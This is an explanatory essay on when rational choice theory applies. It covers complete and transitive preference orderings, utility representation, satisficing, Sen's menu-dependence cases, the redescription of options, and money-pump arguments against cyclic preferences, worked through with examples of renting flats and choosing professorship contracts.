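# When rational choice theory applies: ordered and transitive preferences as a condition on models of goal-seeking behaviour

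## Goal-seeking models and the preference ordering they assume

Rational choice theory is a family of models that explain behaviour as the pursuit of goals. A person, or in some models a household, firm or state, has several options, prefers some to others, and chooses the one they prefer most. Economists have built much of their account of markets on this idea, and political scientists, sociologists and philosophers also use it.

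A goal-seeking model can pick out an action only if the chooser can compare the options and the comparisons are consistent with one another. To guarantee this, economists usually assume that the chooser ranks all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. People do not always have such a ranking. Some of the theory's results fail without this assumption, while others need only part of it.

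### From a ranking to a choice

Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, breaks rational choice into three steps. The agent asks what is desirable, then what is feasible, and then chooses the most desirable feasible option. An *option* is something the agent can choose, described in every respect that matters to the choice, and a *menu* is the set of options available on a given occasion.

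Because the agent settles what is desirable before looking at what is available, the ranking does not depend on the menu. Someone who ranks the bus above the taxi when those are the only ways home still ranks it above the taxi on a day when the trains are running. This independence makes the model predictive, because an observer who knows the ranking can work out what the agent will choose from a menu the agent has never faced.

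Predicting a choice from a preference ranking also requires knowing which options the chooser believes are available. Hausman illustrates this in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo could elope with Juliet and would much prefer to, but he takes poison because he believes she is dead. The rest of this section follows the simplest version of the theory, in which the chooser knows which options are available.

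### Weak preference and the conditions on it

The basic relation is *weak preference*, which holds when the chooser considers x at least as good as y. Rubinstein imagines a long questionnaire that has a yes-or-no question for every pair of options: is x at least as good as y? Asking the question in both directions gives four possible combinations of answers for each pair.

| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Relation between x and y |
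|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for x |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for y |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Preferential gap: the chooser has no ranking of the two |

*Completeness* requires that, for every pair, at least one option is at least as good as the other, so the last row never occurs. *Transitivity* requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z. A weak preference that meets both requirements is an *ordering*.

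*Acyclicity* requires only that no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point. Every transitive weak preference is acyclic, but an acyclic one may not be transitive. If a person strictly prefers x to y and y to z but is indifferent between x and z, their strict preferences form no cycle. Their weak preference still violates transitivity, because z is at least as good as x and x is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as y.

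The questionnaire has no box for strength of feeling, and none for "it depends". Those omissions are assumptions too, though less conspicuous ones.

### Four flats to rent

Suppose a tenant has four flats to choose from.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Journey to work | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £800 | 40 minutes | 50 m² |
| B | £900 | 20 minutes | 40 m² |
| C | £1,000 | 30 minutes | 60 m² |
| D | £1,100 | 50 minutes | 30 m² |

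Consider first a tenant, Anna, who does not care about floor area and counts each minute of the journey as equivalent to £5 a month in rent. For her, A and B both come to £1,000, C to £1,150 and D to £1,350. This gives an ordering in which she is indifferent between A and B, strictly prefers both to C, and strictly prefers C to D. She will take A or B. If somebody else takes A, she will rent B, and if both are taken, she will rent C. The prediction can change with the available options without any change in her preferences.

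Bela cares about all three attributes and compares flats two at a time, preferring whichever wins on at least two of them. Rubinstein gives this procedure as one source of intransitivity. A beats B on rent and area, B beats C on rent and journey, and C beats A on journey and area. D loses to all three. Bela has a definite preference in every pair, but these preferences do not form a ranking. The full menu has no best flat, because for each one there is another that he strictly prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences*, a cycle through all the serious candidates gives the chooser no help in deciding among them.

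Clara cares about rent and journey but has no rate at which she would trade one for the other. She counts one flat as at least as good as another only if it costs no more and is no further away. So she strictly prefers B to C, and any of the others to D, but she has a preferential gap between A and B, and another between A and C. Her preferences are consistent with ranking A above B, between B and C, or below C. They are transitive, but she prefers no flat to A or to B, so the model cannot single out one of the two.

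The gaps in Clara's preferences differ from indifference. If she were indifferent between A and B, and between A and C, transitivity would make her indifferent between B and C, but she clearly prefers B. A gap also doesn't always prevent her from having a best option. If somebody else rents A, she has a best flat among the remaining three.

### Why an ordering is what a utility function needs

A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that x's number is at least as high as y's exactly when x is at least as good as y. On a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the weak preference is an ordering. This result appears in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), and its proof is short.

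Suppose first that a utility function exists. For any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c. The preference the numbers represent must have the same two properties, so it is complete and transitive.

Now suppose the preference is an ordering, and let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as. This count includes x, since completeness makes every option at least as good as itself. Take any two options x and y.

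- If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. Hence u(x) ≥ u(y).
- If x is not at least as good as y, then by completeness y is at least as good as x, and y's count covers everything in x's count. It also covers y itself, which x's count leaves out. Hence u(y) ≥ u(x) + 1, and so u(x) < u(y).

So u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y, and u is a utility function.

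For Anna, the count gives 4 to both A and B, 2 to C and 1 to D. Rubinstein's own proof instead removes the worst options, then the worst of those that remain, and so on, and uses the number of the round in which an option is removed as its utility. This gives 1 to D, 2 to C and 3 to both A and B. Both sets of numbers are correct, as is any other set with the same order. The difference between 4 and 2 does not measure how much Anna prefers B to C.

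The count fails for the other two tenants. Bela's flats A, B and C each score 3, which would make him indifferent among them, but he has a strict preference over every pair. Clara's scores are 3 for B, 2 for A, 2 for C and 1 for D, which would mean that she prefers B to A and is indifferent between A and C, but she holds neither view. The first half of the proof shows that no other choice of numbers would work. Hausman illustrates this with a list on lined paper, with better options on higher rows and ties on the same row. Such a list requires complete preferences, so that every option has a row, and transitive ones, so that no option needs more than one.

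When there are infinitely many options, complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee that a utility function exists. Suppose that rent and floor area can each take any value in a continuous range, and that a tenant always prefers the lower rent and uses area only to break exact ties. These *lexicographic* preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them. Such a function would have to give the largest flat at each rent a higher number than the smallest, so each rent would have its own interval of numbers, and the intervals could not overlap. Each interval would contain a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible rents. This is impossible because the fractions are countable and a continuous range is not. Economists normally exclude such cases by assuming *continuity*, which means roughly that if x is strictly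 preferred to y, small enough changes in either do not reverse the preference. The problem does not arise with actual rents, which are in whole pence and below some ceiling.

### How much a chooser can do without

A utility function requires an ordering, but a weaker condition guarantees that the chooser has something acceptable to choose. An option is *unbeaten* in a menu if the chooser strictly prefers nothing else in the menu to it. If strict preference is acyclic, every finite menu contains an unbeaten option. To find one, the chooser can start at any option and keep moving to one they strictly prefer until the menu contains none. Acyclicity means they never return to an option they have left, so in a finite menu the search must end, and it can end only at an unbeaten option.

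The converse also holds, since the members of any cycle form a menu in which every option is beaten by another. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, proves the corresponding result about behaviour, that a chooser who picks only unbeaten options, whatever the menu, must have acyclic strict preferences. None of this depends on completeness, which is why Clara always has an unbeaten place to live and Bela may not.

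Acyclicity alone permits some odd behaviour. Suppose a tenant strictly prefers flat A to B and B to C, but has no strict preference between A and C. Offered A and C, she might take either. If B is added to the menu, she will not take B, because she prefers A to it, but she will no longer take C either, because she prefers B to it. A flat she would not choose has changed which flats she would accept. Transitive strict preferences exclude this on finite menus, because she would also prefer to C any flat she preferred to B, and so would have rejected C before B was added.

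An analyst can always extend an acyclic strict preference on a finite set to a full ranking without contradicting it, a result that Rubinstein sets as an exercise. In every menu, the chooser prefers no available option to the one ranked highest. But some of the comparisons in the ranking will be the analyst's rather than the chooser's. These added comparisons do no harm if a model assumes only that the agent picks an option to which no other is preferred, but they may do a great deal of harm if the model relies on them.

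Economists have long known that parts of their theory do not need an ordering. In a 1951 passage that Tyson quotes, Kenneth Arrow saw no logical need to rank all options and thought that economists could start from other assumptions if the facts required it. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Rationality* that general equilibrium theory, which studies how prices balance supply and demand in all markets at once, requires neither completeness nor transitivity.

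### Selfishness, calculation and pleasure

Critics often attack rational choice theory for assuming selfishness and other things that an ordering of preferences does not require. The formal conditions would be the same if Anna were choosing a flat for her mother. They do not require good sense either, and Rubinstein allows a rational agent preferences that everybody else regards as contrary to the agent's own interest. Particular economic models often add selfish or material aims, and a critic can fairly object to those models on that ground.

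Rational choice theory does not require conscious calculation. Rubinstein grants that people almost never go through its three steps. The usual defence is that they need only choose *as if* they were maximising. Rubinstein shows that this defence succeeds if, whenever a person's choice from a large menu is also available in a smaller menu drawn from it, the person chooses it there too. If someone always makes a single choice, can choose from at least every pair and every triple of options, and always meets this condition, then some ordering reproduces all the choices. Economists test observed choices against related conditions under the name of revealed preference. Blume and Easley go further and say that only a straw man believes the mind runs a utility-maximising algorithm.

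The third is pleasure, and the confusion comes from the word "utility". In 1789, Jeremy Bentham used it to mean something like a quantity of pleasure or freedom from pain, which he hoped to compute. Blume and Easley describe how economists gradually moved away from that view, beginning with Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto in the 1890s. By the 1930s, economists generally accepted that their theory of demand needed only the order of the options. In the modern sense, an option's utility records its place in a ranking, so utility is not another thing Anna wants besides a cheap flat near work.

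### A purposeful chooser who does not consult a ranking

Even without these extras, the theory is demanding. Simon (1955) argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that there was no evidence that people do, or can, perform the computations it describes when they face choices of any complexity. He used chess as an example. From a position in the middle of a game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best one, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions.

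Simon's alternative is known as *satisficing*. The chooser sets an aspiration level, examines options one after another and takes the first that reaches it. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If he is offered $16,000 on Monday, he sells, and never learns that someone would have offered $25,000 on Tuesday. If the offers had come in the opposite order, he would have sold for $25,000. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

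This man has a goal, and his actions serve it. He could rank the two offers if asked, but his procedure doesn't use that ranking. In another of Simon's cases, a person may have no ranking to use, because she is choosing among jobs that differ in salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, which have no common denominator. She can set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets them all, without deciding whether more money makes up for a worse climate.

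If the aspiration level never moves and the options always come up in the same sequence, an observer can write down an ordering that fits the satisficer's choices and treats the satisficer as a maximiser. But that ordering would put the $16,000 offer above the $25,000 offer only because the $16,000 offer came first. It would reflect the sequence of offers more than the seller's wants, and it would fail as soon as the sequence changed.

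A better reply is that searching has costs, and a sensible seller sets the aspiration level to allow for them. Simon himself showed that, on any given day, the best price to hold out for equals the expected proceeds of keeping the house and continuing to set prices optimally. But to calculate that price, the seller needs virtually complete information about the probabilities of all future offers, which Simon objected that people do not have. The reply therefore shows that satisficing can approximate maximising when somebody has set the level well, but not that the seller has done the maximising.

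Tyson describes both kinds of behaviour with one formula. A chooser accepts any option whose utility is at least some threshold, which may differ from menu to menu but never exceeds the highest utility available. Maximising is the case in which the threshold always equals that highest utility. In his worked example, four options have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. When offered all four, the chooser notices only that the first is worse than the rest, and accepts any of the other three. When offered only those three, the chooser sees the differences more clearly and accepts only the best. The chooser therefore accepts the option worth 1 from the larger menu but rejects it from the smaller one. A maximiser would never do this, yet the chooser still has a consistent ranking of the four options. Inconsistent choices therefore do not prove that a person lacks a ranking, because the menu may have been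 too complicated for the person to apply it.

### Predicting, advising and judging who is better off

People use the theory for three purposes, and an ordering matters to each in a different way. In a 1950 passage quoted by Blume and Easley, the economist Jacob Marschak wrote that one could treat the theory's propositions as idealised approximations to what people do or as recommendations. Hausman describes a third use, in welfare economics, where the aim is to help people move up their own preference rankings.

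Someone who wants to predict or explain people's choices needs it to be true, as a matter of fact, that those people roughly have such an ordering over the menus in question. An adviser needs it to be true that the client would do well to have an ordering and choose by it. A client whose preferences fall short of one may be making a mistake that the adviser can help correct. Blume and Easley complain that many textbooks confuse these two uses. The textbooks defend transitivity by pointing out that a trader could exploit anyone with cyclic preferences, then use it to describe consumers. The possibility of exploitation is a reason to avoid cycles, but it isn't evidence that people do. Blume and Easley call a descriptive theory that rests on such arguments instead of evidence "not science, but metaphysics".

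We can use a person's preference ordering to judge whether they are better off only if we also assume that what they rank higher is better for them. Completeness and transitivity do not imply this, because a person can satisfy both conditions while ranking harmful things highly. An ordering can therefore predict someone's choices accurately and still be a bad guide to their welfare.

The tenants show that preferences can be adequate for one of the three jobs but not for another. Bela's choice between any two flats is perfectly predictable, but his choice from all four is not. An adviser could tell him that his rule for comparing flats will not settle the matter and that he needs another. A welfare economist who went by his preferences would have to count the moves from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B as three improvements, even though they return him to the flat where he started.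 For Clara, we can predict that she will take A or B, and say that she is better off in B than in C. Her current preferences do not determine whether she is better off in A than in C, even though an observer may see her choose between them.

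## Deciding what counts as the same option

Veit's *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (2024) describes a conference lunch where Bob can have steak, salad or sliced peaches. He takes the steak. There is more food than people, so he queues again and, offered the same three dishes, takes the salad. On a third visit he takes the peaches. In the example, a crude sort of economist yells that Bob is irrational.

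The economist has a case if the options are simply "steak", "salad" and "peaches". Bob chose steak over salad on his first visit and salad over steak on his second. He might have been indifferent among all three, but if he would have paid a little to get the steak the first time and the salad the second, no ordering of the three dishes fits his choices.

The mistake is in the list of options. Bob had already eaten a steak when he took the salad, and for a hungry man a first steak is a different option from a second. What Bob has already eaten matters to the choice, so it belongs in the description of the option. Veit prefers to assess Bob's whole strategy rather than each trip to the counter, much as biologists do with a foraging model in which the best rule produces intransitive choices. Both approaches remove the contradiction. But if an economist can always remove a contradiction by redescribing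 the options, no choice could count against the theory.

### Polite guests and strange restaurants

Economists look for contradictions by comparing what someone chooses from different menus. Suppose people take exactly one option from each menu. Someone who takes x when y is also available *reveals a preference* for x over y. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP) requires that someone who reveals a preference for x over y never reveals one for y over x. *Chernoff's condition*, which the "as if" defence of the theory relies on, is weaker. It requires that someone who takes x from a menu still takes x when other options are removed. Anyone who breaks Chernoff's condition also breaks WARP, and anyone who chooses by an ordering without ties satisfies both.

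The economist Amartya Sen, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), challenged such conditions with cases in which sensible people break them. A dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or nothing takes nothing out of politeness, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, explain that this violates WARP because she reveals a preference for nothing over the apple, and then for the apple over nothing. She also breaks Chernoff's condition, since the second menu is the first with an apple added.

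Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu retell another of Sen's cases in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (2009). A woman accepts an invitation to have coffee with a man she met a few hours earlier, rather than go home. When he mentions that she could also smoke marijuana with him, she goes home. Her choices also violate Chernoff's condition, and therefore WARP.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published an older example of the same form in 1957. A man in an unfamiliar city walks into a modest restaurant, where the waiter offers him salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00. In a first-rate restaurant he would have steak, but he doesn't trust this one and orders the salmon. The waiter comes back and apologises for not mentioning that the kitchen also has fried snails and frog's legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak because, in his experience, only good restaurants serve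 those dishes.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the guest from the other two. The guest has a *menu-dependent criterion*, because nobody can state her rule about last pieces without referring to what else is in the basket. The woman and the restaurant customer have *menu-dependent information*, because the added options changed only what they believed about the options they already had. The woman wants to avoid the company of drug users and the customer wants a well-cooked steak, and both could explain this without mentioning a menu.

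This difference affects how an analyst should describe the options. The restaurant customer can keep the same ranking throughout, with a good steak above salmon and salmon above a bad steak. Ordering steak is a gamble between the two steaks, and seeing frog's legs on the menu makes the customer think a good one is more likely. The guest faces no such uncertainty, so the description of her options has to include what else is available. She ranks taking one of several apples above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple.

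To make such descriptions precise, Bhattacharyya and colleagues compare taking an option from one menu with taking it from another. The two count as the same option if they do not differ in the features the chooser's criterion refers to. Taking an apple from a basket of two and taking one from a basket of five do not differ in those features, so they count as the same option, and the model predicts that the guest will take an apple from the basket of five.

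Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept this, even though their method removes the inconsistency from his examples. An analyst who knew nothing about table manners would have had no reason to treat the last apple as a different option from the others.

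### How redescription could empty the theory

The guest's case needs one extra distinction between options. If analysts may add as many distinctions as they like, they can fit an ordering to any pattern of choices.

1. No two choices take place in exactly the same circumstances. At the very least, one comes later than the other.
2. Suppose that any difference in circumstances is enough to make a new option. The analyst may then label every option with the occasion on which it was available.
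3. No labelled option appears on more than one occasion, so no choice can conflict with any other.
4. Let the analyst assign the number 1 to each labelled option that the person took and 0 to each one that the person left. On every occasion the person took the option with the highest number, and any ranking by numbers is complete and transitive.
5. The analyst has used no facts about the person except the choices themselves, and the method works for every possible sequence of choices. The assumption of an ordering therefore rules out none of them.

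This method easily removes the cycle from the preferences of Bela, the tenant who prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A. The analyst labels each flat with the alternative it is compared to. Bela then prefers A-against-B to B-against-A, B-against-C to C-against-B, and C-against-A to A-against-C. These preferences don't form a cycle because they involve six different options. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, removes such a cycle by splitting only one option. If someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, an economist can declare that the two Zs differed slightly in timing or context.

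Saving transitivity this way leaves the theory without predictions. We can't use Bela's ranking of these six options to predict what he will do tomorrow, because the options will have new labels. The ordering also includes comparisons that no choice could test. For example, it ranks A-against-B above A-against-C, but the two can never appear on the same menu.

The same problem arises if the analyst keeps the options fixed and lets the preferences change with the context. As Bossert and Suzumura observe, the hypothesis that people choose what they most prefer has no implications for behaviour if those preferences may vary arbitrarily. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler, whom they cite, look for the smallest number of orderings that can account for a person's choices. The restaurant customer needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Counting the orderings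 at least shows how much the analyst has conceded, since an account that needs a separate ordering for every menu explains nothing.

### Which differences may matter

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The guest's distinction meets this condition because it is reasonable to care about rudeness. Bela's distinction seems to fail it. Flat A has the same rent, journey and floor area whichever flat he compared it with, and it is hard to see why which flat he rejected should matter to someone living there.

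In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson similarly holds that we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two may still reasonably prefer less sugar, so under this principle the two cups are different outcomes.

Gustafsson needs the principle to defend money pumps, which are series of offers that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. A critic might reply that paying for A when you could have kept it is a different and worse outcome than paying for A in other circumstances. An agent that saw it that way could refuse the exploiter's offer and keep its cyclic preferences. Gustafsson answers that rationality requires indifference between the two outcomes, so they are the same outcome.

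Both principles require a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, and part of the theory's appeal was that it seemed to need none. Many of its users have wanted to count any coherent preferences as rationally acceptable, a position philosophers call moderate Humeanism. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) states that Broome aimed to show that this position is unsustainable. The difficulty is that, to criticise Bela's cycle, a moderate Humean must first stop him from saying that he cares about the rival flat, and that means criticising what he cares about.

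Mamou disagrees with Broome, holding that decision theory starts from a description of the problem that is assumed to capture whatever is relevant to the agent. Judging whether that description is legitimate is outside the theory. This is a good answer for someone who wants to predict behaviour. Whether Bela cares about the rival flat is a fact about Bela that an observer can discover without approving or disapproving, just as an anthropologist can record a rule about last apples without sharing it. If facts of this kind can meet Sen's demand for something outside the choices, that demand is not a problem for a predictive theory.

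An adviser is in a harder position. If Bela sincerely insists that A-against-B and A-against-C are different to him, an adviser who follows Mamou must accept this and has no inconsistency to point out. The adviser needs a judgement like Broome's or Gustafsson's to tell Bela that he is making a mistake. That judgement may be modest in Bela's case, but it is more contentious when people care about missed opportunities. The guest and the trader who regrets paying for A both care about what else they could have had. Gustafsson calls the trader's concern irrational, but hardly anyone would say that of the guest's, and neither completeness nor transitivity gives a reason to treat them differently.

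### Settling the description in advance

Hodgson objects that the theory is empty as an explanation. He argues that because utility is unobservable, no evidence can show that people are failing to maximise it, and a theory that fits all behaviour explains little. He notes that economists have applied the same theory to rats and even bacteria. By contrast, the claim that people maximise their money payoffs is testable, and he thinks experiments have refuted it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but real players often behave as if they also cared about fairness and honour.

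A modeller can answer the objection that the theory is untestable by deciding how to describe the options before looking at the data. Suppose the modeller states that the guest distinguishes the last apple from other apples and makes no other distinctions. If the guest then declines the last apple on Tuesday and takes it on Wednesday, the model has failed. The modeller may blame the description and add the day of the week, or how well the guest knows the host, but must then use the new description to predict choices not yet observed. Changing the description after every failure without making new predictions protects the theory much as repeatedly narrowing its domain does.

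Hodgson acknowledges that scientists can seldom test a hypothesis without relying on other hypotheses. He still objects that an explanation should identify a cause, and the modeller answers this objection less fully. We understand the guest's behaviour once we know that she likes apples and was brought up not to take the last one. Most of that explanation comes from her manners, though the ordering keeps the two facts consistent and lets us apply them to new baskets.

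To decide in advance how to describe the options, the modeller has to know which features the chooser will notice. Hudík points out in *When x Becomes x′* that physical features are a poor guide. Two paintings may look identical, but buyers will treat them as different options if they believe one is a forgery. He therefore defines two options as the same for a person when they match in every characteristic that the person perceives and pays attention to. An observer who attends to other characteristics may see an inconsistency where the chooser sees none. The definition helps only if the modeller has separate evidence about attention, such as interviews or earlier choices. Without such evidence, the modeller can call any reversal in the choices being explained a shift of attention.

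The same discipline applies to Bossert and Suzumura's method for social norms. They treat the apple as a single option and list the pairs of menu and option that the norm prohibits. The chosen option must then be at least as good as everything else on the menu that the norm allows. If the list prohibits taking the last apple, the guest can rank apples above nothing and still decline the last one. But a modeller who wrote the list after seeing the guest's choices could fit any of them by prohibiting everything the guest had turned down.

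### What to hold constant

Hodgson is right that nobody can keep the whole environment constant between choices, but an investigator needs to hold constant only what could plausibly matter to the chooser. In the cases above, that means the chooser's tastes, information and state, and the meaning of the menu.

| Held constant | How a change can imitate a cycle | A possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
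| Tastes | Someone grows fonder of fish between the first comparison and the last | Ask the first question again at the end |
| Information | A television report about mad cow disease turns a diner from steak to fish | Give all the facts before the first choice and none afterwards |
| The chooser's state | Bob has already eaten a steak when he chooses the salad | Carry out only one of the choices, drawn at random once they are all made |
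| The meaning of the menu | Taking an apple becomes rude when it is the last one, or frog's legs suggest a good kitchen | Avoid options governed by manners, and explain that the menu is no guide to quality |

These precautions can interfere with each other. Asking many questions in one sitting leaves little time for tastes to change, but it may tire people or teach them something about what they want. Repeating the first question will reveal a lasting change of taste but can miss a brief one.

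Bela's preferences still form a cycle after all four checks. He compares the flats in one afternoon from a single sheet of figures, he moves into none of them until he has finished, and no rule of manners governs which flat he may rent. To explain the cycle away, someone would have to show that he cares which other flat A is compared with, but his rule uses only rent, journey and floor area.

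## Why preferences are said to have to be transitive

Bela prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reasonable redescription of the flats removes the cycle. Many economists and philosophers would call him irrational. Their best-known argument is the money pump, in which somebody uses a person's cyclic preferences to take their money.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955, and *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a version of it. A man has been offered a full professorship, and the dean who is about to confirm the offer has three contracts on his desk.

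| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The man prefers contract A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 matters more to him than rank. He pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and because he still prefers C to A, the dean can offer him the same trades again.

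### How foresight defeats the simple version

The man loses money because he treats each offer as if it were the last. If he knows from the start that the dean will make exactly these three offers, he can use *backward induction*, working out what he would do at the last offer, using that prediction to decide what he would do at the one before, and so on back to the present.

1. At the third offer he would hold B and have paid $40. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he would pay again and finish with A, $60 down.
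2. At the second offer he would hold C and have paid $20. Taking B would lead to A at a total cost of $60. Refusing would leave him with C at a cost of $20, which he prefers, so he would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C at a cost of $20, and refusing leaves him with A. He prefers C, so he pays.

He pays one bribe and stops, and he now has a contract he prefers to the original even after paying for it. He hasn't paid for anything he could have kept for free. The philosopher Frederic Schick made this objection in 1986. Hiding the later offers from the man would not answer the objection, since anybody can lose money to someone who knows more than they do.

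*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) presents a series of offers against which foresight fails to protect people with cyclic preferences. Wlodek Rabinowicz had previously agreed that it protects them. In a simplified version, the dean makes three offers in all, repeats any offer that the man refuses, and charges only for the swap from B back to A. If the man accepts C at the start, he can go on to finish with A less $20, or he can refuse the next offer once and finish with B. He prefers A less $20. If he refuses C at the start, he can predict that he will accept it the second time and then swap it for B. He is therefore choosing between A less $20 and B, so he accepts C at the start and ends up paying $20 for A.

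The argument's weak point is its prediction about what would follow a refusal. The argument concludes that refusing is irrational, so the prediction depends on the man trusting himself to choose rationally just after he has failed to. If he doubts that he would, as he well might, the prediction fails.

### The Upfront Money Pump

To remove this weakness, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) put the payment first in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The man holds A. The dean offers to let him keep it for $20 and make no more offers. If the man refuses, the dean offers him B in exchange for A, free of charge. If he refuses again, the dean offers him C on the same terms. Accepting any offer ends the series, and if he refuses all three, he keeps A for nothing.

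Backward induction starts with the third offer.

| Offer | Accepting gives him | Refusing leads to | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | Accept, since he prefers C to A |
| Second | B | C, through the third offer | Accept, since he prefers B to C |
| First | A less $20 | B, through the second offer | Accept, since he prefers A less $20 to B |

So he pays $20 for a contract he could have kept by saying no three times. Foresight doesn't protect him here, because he learns by looking ahead that refusing would leave him with B.

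The table still includes offers that a rational man would never reach. In this series, though, we need to assume only that he stays rational, and trusts that he will, at every offer he can reach by choosing rationally. The proof is by contradiction.

- Suppose that rational choices could take him to the third offer. At the second, he would trust himself to take C at the third, so refusing B would mean getting C. He prefers B. Refusing it would therefore be irrational, which contradicts the supposition.
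- Suppose that rational choices could take him to the second offer. He would still be rational there, and we have just seen that a rational man would take B. He can predict this at the first offer, so refusing means getting B. He prefers A less $20. Refusing would therefore be irrational, which again contradicts the supposition.

Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that paying need not be irrational too, because a man who expects to take B if he refuses does better by his own preferences if he pays.

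The same method works on a longer cycle if the dean adds an offer for each extra option. The dean can also extract more money if the man would always pay one cent more for the contract he prefers, however much the contracts already cost. In that case, the dean can make a long series of offers, starting with one to keep A for $1,000,000.02, and by backward induction the man should accept it. A professor on $5,000 a year would presumably stop caring about rank long before then, but one small payment is enough for the argument.

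Some philosophers still treat foresight as a sufficient answer to money pumps. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, names two recent examples of this view and sets out the rebuttal in one-syllable words.

The upfront series also has a gap, because it fails against a man who never looks ahead. He would refuse to pay $20 for something he already has, refuse B because he prefers A, and then accept C, without paying anything. The series also fails against a *naive* chooser, who picks an attractive plan without asking whether he will stick to it. He would not plan to pay for A when he could plan to keep it for free. The dean would therefore need to know how the man deliberates before deciding which offers to make. "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated", a later paper by Gustafsson in *Mind*, addresses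 this by proposing a single scheme for people who do not look ahead, people who plan naively, and people with modest foresight.

### What the argument assumes

The upfront version depends on five premises.

- A strict preference survives some small cost. If the man prefers A to B, there is some sum he would pay to have A instead of B.
- He knows the whole series of offers in advance.
- Only what he can still reach matters to his choice. What he has already turned down makes no difference.
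- He expects to choose rationally at any point that rational choices can bring him to.
- Knowingly paying for something he could have kept for free discredits his preferences, however unlikely the situation in which he would do it.

Three of these raise little difficulty. Someone might care only about whole coins, so that no payment would be small enough, but *Money-Pump Arguments* deals with this by replacing the small payment with a small chance of a payment. Full knowledge of the offers makes the argument harder to establish, because the dean cannot rely on a trick. And the argument concerns people who are rational apart from their cyclic preferences, whereas a man who distrusted himself even after choosing well would have a second fault.

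The argument also assumes that his preferences stay the same while he is in the dean's office. Veit reports the complaint that money pumps require preferences to be stable over an entire life. That complaint may be fair if the dean keeps coming back for more trades, but the upfront series could be over in a minute.

The serious disputes are about whether only what he can still reach matters, and about what a willingness to pay would prove.

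### Making a plan and keeping to it

Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can be *resolute*, meaning that they make a plan and keep to it even when they would have chosen differently without it. A resolute man decides to refuse every offer, does so, and keeps contract A and all his money.

But to do this he must turn down the third offer, a free swap from A to C, even though he prefers C. He could plan to hold out for C instead, but then he would have to turn down B, which he prefers to C. He prefers only A and C to paying $20 for A, so any plan that improves on paying requires him at some point to refuse a contract he would rather have. A dieter who refuses cake may have a plan that she prefers to all the others, but whichever plan this man adopts, he prefers another.

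Gustafsson distinguishes six things that resolve might do, and thinks that none of them saves cyclic preferences.

| What resolve does | The man's position when offered C for A | Gustafsson's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides his preference | He prefers C but keeps A | It is irrational to choose against a preference that takes everything into account |
| Changes his preference | He now prefers A | He has escaped by giving up the cycle |
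| Removes his ability to depart from the plan | He can't take C | He plainly still can, and binding himself would be an extra option that the dean never gave him |
| Adds a higher-order preference for steadfastness | He prefers C but has a further preference for sticking to plans | Whatever he cares about already belongs in his overall preferences |
| Makes keeping to the plan part of the outcome | He prefers keeping A as planned to taking C | Having once made a plan is no reason to keep it |
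| Settles a choice only if he doesn't prefer to depart | He takes C | This doesn't protect him from the upfront series |

The version in which resolve overrides preference is the most natural and the hardest to dismiss. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines someone with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings who refuses the trade. This person admits to choosing options they like less than the alternative in the choice at hand, but doesn't care, because no rule requires people to be short-sighted. Gustafsson answers that the reason for the plan has lapsed by the time the man faces the last offer, because the plan was supposed to serve his ends and would now leave him with something he likes less than the alternative.

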